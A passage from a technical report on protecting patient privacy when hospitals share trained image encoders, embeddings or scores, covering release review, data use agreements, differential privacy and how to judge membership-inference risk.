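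Two British projects tried to fill this gap. GRAIMATTER produced DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), which covers the period before a project starts as well as the work inside the trusted research environment. SACRO built tools that simulate attacks on a model a researcher wants to take out of the environment, then write a report and a recommendation for staff. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022), which describes the software, also recommends assessing risk before training. For a large encoder, this could prevent weeks of computing on a model that staff would refuse to release.

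HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes how one environment applies such checks. Staff assess whether the researchers understand the risks and have the right documents, and separately review the trained model. They may refuse to release it, and changing the plan partway through can mean a new assessment and extra cost. Researchers should therefore agree at the start whether a model will leave the environment and in what form.

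Staff who test an encoder only with attacks designed for classifiers might approve it even though it is vulnerable to EncoderMI or attacks based on reconstruction error. The risk also depends on what is exported. A small classifier trained on embeddings is of little use outside the environment without the encoder. But once staff release a fine-tuned encoder, recipients can run white-box attacks on it, and the environment no longer protects the people whose data trained it.

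### Data use agreements

A data use agreement typically names the recipients, limits how they may use the data and forbids them to pass it on. It deters breaches by organisations that could lose funding, future access or their reputation. Tonekaboni and colleagues say that agreements can add protection but do not replace legal duties.

An agreement does not enable the custodian to detect an attack run on the recipient's own computers. A probe for chest tubes uses the same file and almost the same code as a permitted probe for pneumothorax, and it sends nothing to the custodian. The custodian may discover misuse only if someone reports it or visibly acts on what they learned.

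The agreement's wording can also leave gaps. A ban on "re-identification" may not cover attribute inference, because inferring that an unnamed patient had a chest tube does not identify the patient. The agreement should explicitly forbid membership inference, linkage, inference of listed attributes, and combining the file with other releases. It should also specify who may run privacy tests, so that a recipient who finds a leak can report it without admitting to breaking the agreement.

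### Moving a partner from embeddings to scores

Suppose a hospital has trained a private encoder on its archive. It sends a partner hospital embeddings of chest X-rays from 20,000 later patients, for research on collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). A test then shows that the embeddings reveal which patients have chest tubes. The first hospital now sends one pneumothorax score per patient instead of embeddings. It also opens a service that returns the same kind of score for any X-ray the partner uploads.

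| Attack | With the embedding file | With scores and the service |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring chest tubes | Strong | Still strong |
| Inferring attributes unrelated to the diagnosis | Possible with a probe | Much weaker |
| Linking a patient to a new X-ray | Possible, most easily with the encoder | Weak |
| Linking a patient to the same X-ray | Possible, most easily with the encoder | Easy if scores have many decimals |
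| Inferring who trained the encoder | Weak without the encoder | Possible through the service |

Restricting access to the embeddings gives the least protection against inferring the presence of chest tubes, the attribute that prompted the restriction. In the Dunedin X-rays, the pneumothorax score alone predicted chest tubes almost as well as the full embeddings did. Most of this inference comes from the diagnosis, which the partner is allowed to know.

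Rounding helps here, unlike in the copying experiments. If the partner already has one of the original X-rays, it can upload the image and search the file for the same score. A score with eight decimals would probably match only one patient. With two decimals there are only 101 possible scores, so about 200 patients share each one on average, although an unusual score may still belong to only a few.

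Unlike the embedding file, the service lets the partner query the encoder with an X-ray of anyone it suspects was in the training archive. One rounded score reveals little about whether that person was included, but the hospital should test this attack before opening the service. If the partner needs results only for the 20,000 patients, the hospital can send those scores instead of opening the service.

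The partner still has the old file of embeddings, so every attack on those embeddings works as well as before. The agreement can require the partner to delete the file, but the hospital cannot reliably check that no copy remains.

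## Applying differential privacy

Unlike access restrictions, differential privacy limits how much information about any one person gets into the weights or embeddings. The custodian adds random noise during training, or to embeddings before release, and can then prove a limit on what any attack could achieve, including attacks not yet invented. The proof covers only the data that the noise protects, so the custodian has to state whose data that is.

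### The definition and the limit on membership inference

Take two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that $D$ contains one extra record. A training procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible encoders,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

and the inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The probabilities come from the randomness in training. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the procedure is almost as likely to produce any given encoder without the record as with it.

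The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let $O$ be the set of all encoders for which an attack would label the extra record a member. If the record was in the training data, the chance of getting such an encoder is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, the chance is the false-positive rate. The definition therefore becomes, as Kulynych and Honkela (2026) write in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*,

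$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

At a false-positive rate of 1%, an epsilon of 1 limits an attack's true-positive rate to 2.7%. This holds even if the attacker has the weights, knows how training worked and has every other record in the training set. If one candidate in ten is a member, no more than about 23% of the people the attack flags can be members. Jebreel and colleagues' standard for disclosure, described earlier, required a true-positive rate 171 times the false-positive rate. Any epsilon below 5.1 rules that out, apart from the small allowance $\delta$.

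A procedure that published each record in full with a probability of one in 100,000 would satisfy differential privacy with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0.00001$. With a million patients, it would expose ten of them on average. Custodians therefore usually set $\delta$ below one divided by the number of records.

At an epsilon of 8, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, and the formula gives no useful limit at a false-positive rate of 1%. The swapped inequality limits the true-positive rate to 99.97%, which is almost no protection. Many private encoders have an epsilon of about this size, so it matters how developers reach it and whether the limit can be tightened.

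### Private training step by step

The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each training step goes as follows:

1. **Sample a batch.** Include each record independently with a small, fixed probability.
2. **Compute a separate gradient for each record.** Ordinary training needs only their sum.
3. **Clip.** Shorten any gradient longer than a chosen length $C$ to exactly $C$, without changing its direction.
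4. **Add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, then add a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the sum.
5. **Update the weights** using the noisy sum.
6. **Track the budget.** An accounting program calculates epsilon for the chosen $\delta$ from the sampling probability, $\sigma$ and the number of steps so far. Training stops before epsilon passes its limit.

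In symbols, with $g_i$ as the gradient for record $i$, $\lambda$ as the learning rate and $\theta$ as the weights,

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\lambda\Big(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} g_i\min\!\big(1,\tfrac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

Suppose the clipping threshold $C$ is 1. An ordinary X-ray has the gradient (0.3, 0.4) and an unusual one has (3, 4). Their lengths are 0.5 and 5, so without clipping the unusual X-ray would have ten times the influence. Clipping leaves the first gradient unchanged and shortens the second to (0.6, 0.8). The sum is (0.9, 1.2), and noise with a standard deviation of 1 would nearly hide it. With 1,000 X-rays of each kind, the sum would be 1,000 times as large but the noise would stay the same size. The encoder can therefore learn what many records have in common, but very little that appears in only one.

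In *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. To reach an epsilon of 10, they used batches of about 2,048, a $\sigma$ of 1.14 and 1,200 steps, so the encoder used each photograph about 55 times. Many of the encoders that earlier attacks succeeded against had made 800 to 2,000 passes over their data. A privacy budget therefore also forces developers to limit repeated passes, which are one of the main causes of leakage.

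Several common practices can invalidate the stated epsilon. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often shuffle the data into fixed batches but report the epsilon for independent sampling, even though the proof of that epsilon does not cover shuffling. Developers also have to remove layers that normalise each record using the rest of its batch, because these layers let one record affect the others' gradients. If a developer trains ten versions on the private data and keeps the best, all ten count towards the privacy budget.

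### Why a large epsilon protects more than it seems to

A single pair such as $\varepsilon=8$, $\delta=0.00001$ leaves out most of what the accounting program knows. DP-SGD satisfies many pairs at once, with a larger epsilon for each smaller $\delta$, and together they limit attacks more tightly than any one of them. Gaussian differential privacy summarises them all in a single number, $\mu$. Under this guarantee, detecting membership is at least as hard as looking at one random number and saying whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on $\mu$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The limit is then

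$$\mathrm{TPR}\le\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR})+\mu\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kulynych and Honkela's tables give the following limits at a false-positive rate of 1%, with $\delta=0.00001$. The third column applies the simpler formula to the pair alone.

| $\mu$ | Epsilon | Highest true-positive rate, from the pair alone | Highest true-positive rate, from $\mu$ |
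|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 81% | 9.2% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | Over 99.9% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 37.2% |

By the same calculation, an epsilon of 8 allows about 25%, which is real but not strong protection. If one candidate in ten is a member, an attack that reached this limit would be right about 74% of the time when it flagged someone as a member.

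Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, found that $\mu$ describes the privacy of real DP-SGD runs almost exactly. For one image classifier, the usual single pair of epsilon and $\delta$ would allow an attack a true-positive rate of 99.95% at a false-positive rate of 10%, but the full set of pairs allows only 61%. They also show that a model with an epsilon of 8 at $\delta=10^{-9}$ can be more private in every respect than one with an epsilon of 6 at $\delta=10^{-5}$. A custodian comparing encoders should therefore ask for $\mu$, or recalculate each epsilon at the same $\delta$.

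### Why audits find less leakage than the limit allows

Real attacks usually succeed much less often than even the tighter limit allows. Li and colleagues attacked their own encoders using the weights and the training loss. With an epsilon of 10, the attack identified at most 2.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 10.4% to 65.2% for encoders trained without differential privacy. On two of the four datasets it identified 0.0%, which is worse than the 1% expected from guessing, so the attack may have been weak or the test small.

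An audit uses an attack's success rate to calculate a lower bound on epsilon. For example, an attack that finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% shows that epsilon is at least $\ln(0.10/0.01)\approx 2.3$. A better attack could raise this bound, so an audit cannot show that the true epsilon is low.

Some of the shortfall comes from assumptions in the proof. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) points out that the analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model after every step, while most recipients see only the final one. A partner in joint training comes closer to the assumed attacker. The limit must also hold for the most exposed record anyone could construct, and ordinary records are less exposed. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) analyses protection against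 more realistic attackers, who do not already have nearly all the training data.

Sample size limits audits too. Auditors typically train many models with a planted record, called a canary, and many without it. Even if an attack made no mistakes on 500 models of each kind, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate would be about 0.6%, so the audit could not show that epsilon was above roughly 5.1. Auditors often get around this limit by assuming that the errors follow a Gaussian curve, or by choosing the threshold that gives the highest epsilon on the same scores they use for the reported result. The second method inflates the result. When *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) corrected one published audit of final models, the audit's estimates fell by 32% where the proven epsilon was 1 and by 5% where it was 24.

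Organisations cannot rely on the gap between the measured and proven epsilon for extra protection. Modi and colleagues report that audits with carefully designed canaries have come within about 30% of the proven epsilon, in some cases using only the final model. Someone whose scan resembles such a canary may have little more protection than the proof guarantees.

Modi and colleagues also tried to widen the gap between the proven guarantee and the leakage that audits find. Their method periodically drops the training records that look most unusual, such as those with the largest gradients, without weakening the guarantee. Existing audits then found almost no leakage. The researchers acknowledge that either the models really leak less or nobody has yet designed the right audit. Hospitals have a further reason for caution, because the dropped records could be those of patients with rare diseases.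 A custodian making a promise to patients should rely on the proven figure and use audits mainly to catch mistakes in the code.

### Why contrastive training is harder to make private

DP-SGD assumes that each record affects only its own gradient. In contrastive learning on X-rays, the loss for one image depends on how similar it is to every other image in the batch, so adding a record changes all the gradients. If the batch has $B$ records and each gradient is clipped to norm $C$, each existing gradient can change by up to $2C$, and the new record adds up to $C$. The total can therefore change by up to $(2B+1)C$, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that change.

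The table compares ways of dealing with this for a batch of 2,048, with all lengths in multiples of $C$. "Largest signal" is the maximum length of the sum of clipped gradients.

| Training method | What the developer clips | Largest change from one record | Largest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, ordinary DP-SGD | Each record's gradient | 4,097 | 2,048 |
| Contrastive, DP-CLIP | The whole batch's gradient | 2 | 1 |
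| Contrastive, DP-GCL | The gradient of each of 128 groups | 2 | 128 |
| Masked reconstruction, DP-SGD | Each record's gradient | 1 | 2,048 |

DP-CLIP fixes the first problem but creates another, because a larger batch no longer produces a larger signal. DP-GCL, Li and colleagues' method, randomly divides the batch into groups of about 16 records, compares records only within their group, and clips each group's gradient to a length of at most $C$. Changing one record then affects only one group's gradient, and because its length is at most $C$ before and after the change, the difference is at most $2C$. The method needs both the within-group comparisons and the separate clipping. If the developer clipped each group separately but still compared records across the whole batch, one record could change all 128 gradients.

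Another method, Logit-DP, clips the gradient for each pair of records before adding the gradients together. It took about 60 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with one hour for DP-GCL, and its encoders were less useful.

Small groups limit contrastive learning, which works better when each record is compared with more of the others. Without differential privacy, Li and colleagues got better results from larger groups. With it, groups of about 4 to 16 worked best, because having more groups increased the signal relative to the noise. The grouping has to be random. Putting similar scans together would make the comparisons more instructive, but adding one scan could then move others between groups and invalidate the privacy proof.

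Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a different objective, as the last row of the table shows. ViP and DP-Cap, two well-known private encoders from 2024, were trained with masked reconstruction and image captioning, respectively. With either objective, the loss for one record does not depend on the others. A custodian who has not yet chosen an objective should consider masked reconstruction for this reason alone, though nobody seems to have compared it with DP-GCL on medical data at the same epsilon.

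### What private training costs in accuracy

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders with DP-GCL and measured how accurately a linear probe could classify new images. Camelyon contains small patches of tissue slides, and EuroSAT contains satellite images. The last column shows how much of the improvement from ordinary training remained at an epsilon of 10.

| Data | Training images | Untrained encoder | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 10 | No privacy | Improvement kept |
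|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 21,000 | 50.5% | 52.3% | 59.1% | 88.4% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 30.6% | 37.6% | 42.3% | 60.3% | 39% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55,000 | 76.0% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 92.6% | 42% |
| Camelyon | 269,538 | 69.7% | 77.5% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 63% |

Private training kept more of the improvement on larger datasets, as the theory predicts, but the four datasets differ in many other ways, so they are weak evidence for a trend. With an epsilon of 1 and only 21,000 images, private training was barely better than no training.

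Starting from a public encoder helps, but training with differential privacy can still give much worse results than training without it. On ROCO, a collection of radiology images with captions, the public encoder ranked the right caption among its top ten for 20.5% of images. Further training raised this to 37.5% with differential privacy at an epsilon of 10, and to 58.3% without differential privacy.

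The most relevant medical result comes from Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. They used DP-SGD at an epsilon of 7.93 to train an encoder on 153,255 chest X-rays from Boston, labelled for five findings. They then trained the encoder further on five other X-ray collections, as an organisation receiving it would, and compared it with three alternatives. The values are average AUROCs for detecting the five findings.

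| Starting encoder | Recipient trains without privacy | Recipient trains with epsilon of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ordinary training | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| Chest X-rays, private training | 0.844 | 0.772 |
| Natural images without labels (DINOv3) | 0.857 | 0.732 |
| Natural images with labels (ImageNet) | 0.846 | 0.668 |

Protecting the Boston patients with differential privacy lowered AUROC by about 0.03 if the recipient trained without it and by about 0.05 if the recipient also trained privately. More importantly, a recipient who trained without privacy did slightly better with either public encoder than with the private chest X-ray encoder. Sharing the private encoder would therefore have exposed patients to some risk without benefiting that recipient. The private encoder was clearly useful only when the recipient also trained privately.

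This comparison may favour the chest X-ray encoders, because they had already learned to detect the same five findings. Their private training also used half the usual learning rate, so the starting weights may not explain the whole difference.

Differential privacy can reduce performance more for some groups of patients than for others, and averages across all patients obscure this. When recipients trained without privacy, the gap in AUROC between the best and worst age groups averaged 0.061 for the private encoder and 0.039 for the ordinary one. Patients aged 70 or over usually had the worst results. Clipping and noise suppress patterns that appear in only a few records, which protects unusual patients but also means the encoder learns less about them.

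A custodian with a small archive may do better to start from public weights and privately train only a small part of the network, since DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested this with LoRA, which trains small additions to an otherwise frozen network. LoRA beat training the whole network in 11 of 12 comparisons under private training, and raised the AUROC by 0.10 on average when they started from ImageNet weights. The privacy guarantee covers people in the custodian's archive, but not those in the public training data.

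### Records, patients and organisations

An epsilon means little without its privacy unit, which is whatever $D$ contains and $D'$ lacks. Both of the studies above protect single records. If a patient contributed $k$ records, the guarantee for the patient is weaker. Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, give the general conversion:

$$\varepsilon_k=k\varepsilon,\qquad \delta_k=\delta\,(1+e^{\varepsilon}+e^{2\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon})$$

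For a patient with 20 X-rays, a record-level $\epsilon$ of 0.5 becomes a patient-level $\epsilon$ of 10. The increase in $\delta$ is easier to overlook and weakens the guarantee more. $\delta$ is multiplied by about 34,000, so a value of 0.00001 becomes 0.34, which would allow the guarantee to fail completely about a third of the time. For a heart recording cut into 17,000 windows, a record-level $\epsilon$ of 0.5 becomes 8,500. Camelyon has a similar problem, because one patient's slide supplies many patches.

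To protect patients directly, the developer has to sample all of a patient's records together and clip their combined gradient, so that the patient's influence is at most $C$ however many records there are. For DP-GCL, keeping each patient's records in one randomly chosen group should have a similar effect, although Li and colleagues did not test this. The drawback is that the signal now depends on the number of people. The heart-trace dataset MITDB has thousands of windows but only 47 people, far too few for useful private training. The developer also needs to know which records belong to the same patient, and one of the five X-ray collections that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used has no patient identifiers.

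The usual definition is also limited because it compares training with and without a record. This suits an attacker who wants to know whether someone took part, but one who already knows that and wants to learn what the person's record contains has to distinguish between two versions of the record. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so setting $k=2$ in the conversion above gives the general guarantee, and an epsilon of 4 becomes 8. Pradhan and colleagues built attacks of this kind on private models and found more leakage than the usual epsilon would permit. A custodian who wants to protect the contents of training records should ask for the epsilon under "substitute adjacency", where $D$ and $D'$ have the same number of records but differ in one.

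**Organisation-level protection** would hide whether a whole hospital or drug company took part. Suppose ten hospitals each send one update, clipped to length $C$, in each of 100 rounds, so that each round's sum has a length of at most $10C$. Because every hospital takes part in every round, random sampling adds no protection, and an epsilon of 10 requires $\sigma=\sqrt{100}/2=5$. The largest possible signal is then twice the noise on a single weight. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, it was about 56 times the noise, and the model still lost a good deal of accuracy. The consortium would need around 280 hospitals to reach the same ratio.

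Under a strong organisation-level guarantee, the encoder would be almost the same with or without any one partner's data, so it could learn little that only one partner knows. Companies join projects like MELLODDY largely to gain that knowledge. A consortium of ten is therefore better off using differential privacy to protect individual patients or compounds, and secure aggregation and contracts to protect the partners.

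### Why private training does not protect people embedded later

Private training limits how much the encoder depends on its training records, but not how much an embedding depends on the record being embedded. In the Dunedin tests, RAD-DINO's weights contained nothing about the patients, equivalent to an epsilon of 0, but a probe on embeddings of their records still detected chest tubes with an AUROC of 0.934.

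To protect these people with differential privacy, the custodian has to add noise to the embeddings themselves. Mi, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the standard approach in *Flexible Differentially Private Vertical Federated Learning with Adaptive Feature Embeddings*. The custodian shortens any embedding longer than $t$ to length $t$. Replacing one person's record with any other can then move the embedding by at most $2t$. For an epsilon below 1, the noise on each number needs a standard deviation of

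$$s=\frac{2t}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

With $t=1$, $\varepsilon=0.9$ and $\delta=0.00001$, $s$ is about 10.8. The noise added to an embedding of 768 numbers therefore has a length of about $10.8\times\sqrt{768}\approx 298$, while the embedding has a length of at most 1.

Reducing the number of dimensions would shorten the noise vector but would not make the embedding much more useful. Two embeddings can be at most 2 apart, which is 0.19 standard deviations of the noise, so even the best possible probe could reach an AUROC of only about 0.55 on individual patients. This limit applies to the permitted diagnosis as well as the chest tube, because the noise hides both equally. At an epsilon of 10, the limit rises to 0.92 for both. Unlike attribute erasure, this kind of noise cannot target one attribute and spare another.

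### Distance-based relaxations

Some methods reduce the noise by promising less. Under metric differential privacy, the protection depends on how far apart two inputs are:

$$\Pr[M(x)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon\,d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in O]$$

Here $M$ is the procedure that adds the noise, $x$ and $x'$ are embeddings, and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between them. Epsilon is now a rate per unit of distance, so it isn't directly comparable with an ordinary epsilon. If two embeddings can be up to 2 apart, a metric epsilon of 10 guarantees only an ordinary epsilon of 20.

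The toy X-rays from the start of the report show what this does and does not promise. With a metric epsilon of 10:

| Pair of X-rays | Distance | Effective epsilon | One can be more likely than the other by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, both healthy | 0.14 | 1.4 | 4 |
| C and D, collapsed lung with and without a tube | 0.61 | 6.1 | 440 |
| A and C, healthy and collapsed | 1.24 | 12.4 | 240,000 |

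The method makes it hard to tell the two healthy patients apart while leaving the diagnosis visible. However, it does little to hide the chest tube, because the tube moves the embedding a long way. The encoder determines these distances, which need not reflect how sensitive a difference is. The method may also do little against linkage, since the embeddings of two scans of one person tend to be much closer together than those of different people.

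High dimensions weaken the privacy guarantee further. A common way to meet the definition is to add noise in a random direction, with an average length equal to the number of dimensions divided by epsilon. For 768 dimensions and an epsilon of 10, that length is about 77. To make the noise no longer than an embedding of length 1, epsilon has to be at least 768, and at 768 two embeddings only 0.14 apart have an effective epsilon of 109. An attacker who had both originals could tell about 97% of the time which one a noisy embedding came from. A custodian who uses such a method should judge the noisy file by running the probing and linkage tests on it, rather than by its epsilon.

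### Releasing averages instead of embeddings

Noise reduces accuracy much less when the recipient needs facts about a group. Replacing one person among 10,000 moves the group's average embedding by at most $2/10{,}000$. Under the same settings as before, the average needs noise with a length of about 0.03. If the custodian added noise to each embedding and the recipient averaged the results, the remaining noise would have a length of about 3. Adding noise once, after averaging, is therefore 100 times as accurate, but it requires a custodian who can be trusted with the original embeddings.

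Averages are enough for a simple classifier. The custodian could release the average embedding of the 3,196 Dunedin X-rays with a pneumothorax and the average of the 16,041 without one. The recipient would run the public encoder on its own patients' X-rays and check which average each embedding is closer to. If the diagnoses need no protection, the noise on the pneumothorax average has a length of about 0.09. Because this noise is spread over 768 dimensions, it changes the score of a new X-ray by only about 0.003.

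Noisy averages work badly for rare conditions. An average over 50 patients needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on each number, which is enough to hide many real differences between diagnoses. Each further average that includes the same people uses more of the privacy budget.

For recipients who need data that resembles individual records, *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) clusters the embeddings with differential privacy and uses the result to generate synthetic embeddings, which a decoder can turn into images. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on the synthetic images did well even with a small epsilon, provided the decoder was trained on images similar to the private ones. A hospital may not have a suitable public decoder for its scans. The clusters may also barely reflect a small group of unusual patients, so the custodian should check how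 well the synthetic data represents them.

None of these releases prevents imputation, such as guessing from a patient's diagnosis that they have a chest tube. Differential privacy limits what a recipient learns from one person's data, and this guess would be just as accurate without that patient's data.

### Noise in vertical training

In vertical federated learning, feature holders have to send an embedding for each person, so they cannot send averages instead. Mi and colleagues have each feature holder clip its embeddings and add noise before sending them. This is the right place to add noise, unlike in the bank-fraud design described earlier.

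The noise formula covers a single release, but a feature holder sends a new embedding of the same person in every pass over the data. The label holder can combine these embeddings, so 50 passes at an epsilon of 0.9 each add up to an epsilon of about 6. Partners should therefore check whether a stated epsilon covers one message or all of training, and whether it includes the predictions made afterwards. Once the encoder stops changing, a feature holder can store one noisy embedding per person and send the same copy each time, so repeated requests reveal nothing more.

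Mi and colleagues try to recover accuracy by stretching the embeddings before adding the noise. Real embeddings often occupy only part of the allowed range, so the feature holder estimates the largest distance between them and rescales them to make that distance $2t$. This seems to undermine the privacy guarantee, because the scale depends on private data. One unusual customer can change the scale, and therefore everyone else's embedding in the batch, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change in one person's embedding. It would be safer to choose the scale from public data and clip again after stretching.

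Vertical training is poorly suited to strong differential privacy, even when the guarantee is sound. It is meant to improve predictions about individuals, but with an epsilon below 1, a single noisy embedding can carry almost no information about an individual. A bank that needs its partner's data to assess a single payment will have to accept a large epsilon, and the partner should then run the attribute inference tests on the noisy embeddings before sending any.

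## Deciding whether the remaining risk permits sharing

Testing and defences rarely remove all the risk, so the custodian has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That depends on how often a real attacker's inferences about people would be correct, and on what a correct inference would reveal.

### False alarms

The attack from earlier sections finds 6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 of 100,000 people are members, it flags 60 members and 990 non-members, so only 5.7% of the people it flags are members. Even an attack that found all 1,000 members at the same false-positive rate would flag 990 non-members, and only about half of the people it flagged would be members.

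Reducing false alarms would help the attacker much more. For 95% of the flagged records to be members, an attacker who finds 60 members would have to cut the false alarms from 990 to three. This needs a very precise threshold, which is hard to set without the target model's own training data. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues tested the Likelihood-Ratio Attack on a well-trained classifier of small photographs, using only shadow models to set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. The actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely. On average, 91% of the flagged records were members when one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% when one in a hundred was.

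An attack's false alarms can also cause harm. If the encoder was trained on data from HIV patients and an employer acts on the list of people the attack flags, 990 people who were never in the training data will be suspected of having HIV.

### What the attacker already knows

An attacker interested in one person doesn't need to search 100,000. What matters then is how likely that person was to be a member before the attack. If $p$ is that probability and $P$ is the probability after a positive result,

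$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The example attack multiplies the odds by six. The starting probabilities below are invented.

| What the attacker knows about the person | Before the attack | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the region | 1% | 5.7% |
| Is a patient at a participating hospital | 10% | 40% |
| Has the disease and attends the main clinic for it | 50% | 86% |

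The attacker in the last row is the most certain but learns the least, because they already know the diagnosis. The worst case is an attacker who has good reason to suspect membership but doesn't already know the fact it would reveal. Suppose someone attends an infectious-disease clinic where 40% of patients have HIV, and the clinic trained an encoder on all of its patients with HIV and nobody else. A positive result from the membership attack raises the chance that this person has HIV from 40% to 80%.

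The attacker also needs some of the target's data to begin with. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore rate a leak both by what it reveals and by how much the attacker must already know. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the group, told MIT News that an attacker who already had a dozen dated laboratory results would gain little: "why would I need to attack a large foundation model for more?" This argument is convincing for detailed hospital records but less so for a heart trace, which a wearable-monitor company may hold without knowing anything about the person's treatment.

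### Is membership inference a serious threat?

Jebreel and colleagues, whose 2026 critical review found membership inference to be a weak threat in practice, count an attack as a genuine threat only if it meets five conditions:

1. The training data makes a sensitive disclosure possible.
2. The model is not badly overfitted.
3. The model is accurate enough that someone would deploy it.
4. At least 95% of the people flagged are members when one candidate in ten is a member.
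5. The attacker can afford the computing.

One review covered 13 well-known attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 of the 61 met the condition on precision. The reviewers could judge overfitting in 37 cases, and in only seven of these did the model meet both of the conditions that applied to it. Eight of the attacks needed a lot of computation, and none met all of the last four conditions at once. The reviewers advise custodians to accept the loss of accuracy from differential privacy only if the training data makes an unequivocal disclosure possible.

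The first condition rests on an argument called the membership paradox. If the training data covers a whole population, everybody already knows who the members are. If it covers only part of the population, a person can plausibly claim that the matching record belongs to someone else. That claim is plausible for a table of ages and postcodes, because many people share the same values. It is much less plausible for an X-ray or a heart trace, which is unlikely to match anyone else's. A disease registry that covers half of a country's patients is also a counterexample, since nobody knows in advance who is in it but everyone in it has the disease.

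The best reply is *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026). For each of seven medical datasets, the team trained 200 classifiers on random selections of patients. They then measured, for each patient separately, how well an attack could distinguish the classifiers trained on that patient's data from the rest. Averaged over all patients, the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a few patients they were almost perfect. These results can't be dismissed as the product of overfitting or inaccurate classifiers, because the team had taken steps against overfitting and the classifiers were nearly as accurate as published ones.

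The reply also goes a long way towards meeting the condition on precision. Suppose the attack has an AUROC of 0.95 for one patient, and the scores from classifiers with and without that patient follow bell curves of equal width. Then

$$\text{TPR}=\Phi\big(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.95)+\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\big)$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is 22%. If the patient had a one in ten chance of being a member, a positive result would be right 96% of the time, just above the review's standard.

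However, to set that threshold, an attacker would need to know how models respond to this patient's record with and without training on it, which usually takes many shadow models. Knolle and colleagues also tried a low-compute attack, with one existing model for comparison and no specialised hardware. It had AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65 on two public chest X-ray classifiers. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so these scores may partly reflect differences between hospitals. The study therefore shows that a well-resourced attacker could expose a few patients with confidence, but not that a low-compute attack could.

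Some patients remained exposed when the attacker had only basic information, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, or one lead of a 12-lead ECG. This weakens the argument that an attacker must already have the whole record. The number of exposed patients also depends heavily on the model. In a collection of skin photographs, the attack did not reach an AUROC of 0.95 for any patient with a small network, but it reached at least that level for about one in ten with a much larger one.

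Neither study tested encoders directly, but similar results apply to classifiers that recipients train on embeddings. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) repeated the patient-level audit on classifiers trained on frozen chest X-ray embeddings from RAD-DINO. The attack had an AUROC of at least 0.9 for 1.4% of patients when the classifier was linear and for 59.6% when it was a small neural network, although the two classifiers were about equally accurate. A recipient who trains a neural network on a released file of embeddings and publishes the network could therefore expose the people in the file to membership inference, even if their data was not used to train the encoder.

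Both audits scored each patient by their highest-scoring record, which makes patients with many records look more exposed. Askari and Golnari found that this choice produced most of the apparent effect of having more images. A custodian should also report the average score across each patient's records.

The review is right that most people flagged in a broad search would be flagged wrongly. But a custodian who relied on that average would overlook the patients for whom the attack works well, and the decision has to protect them.

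### The EU's draft test for anonymity

The custodian also needs to know whether the law treats what it shares as personal data, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted draft guidance on this for consultation on 7 July 2026. Under the draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, using means reasonably likely to be used, even without knowing their name. For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant, but it need not be zero.

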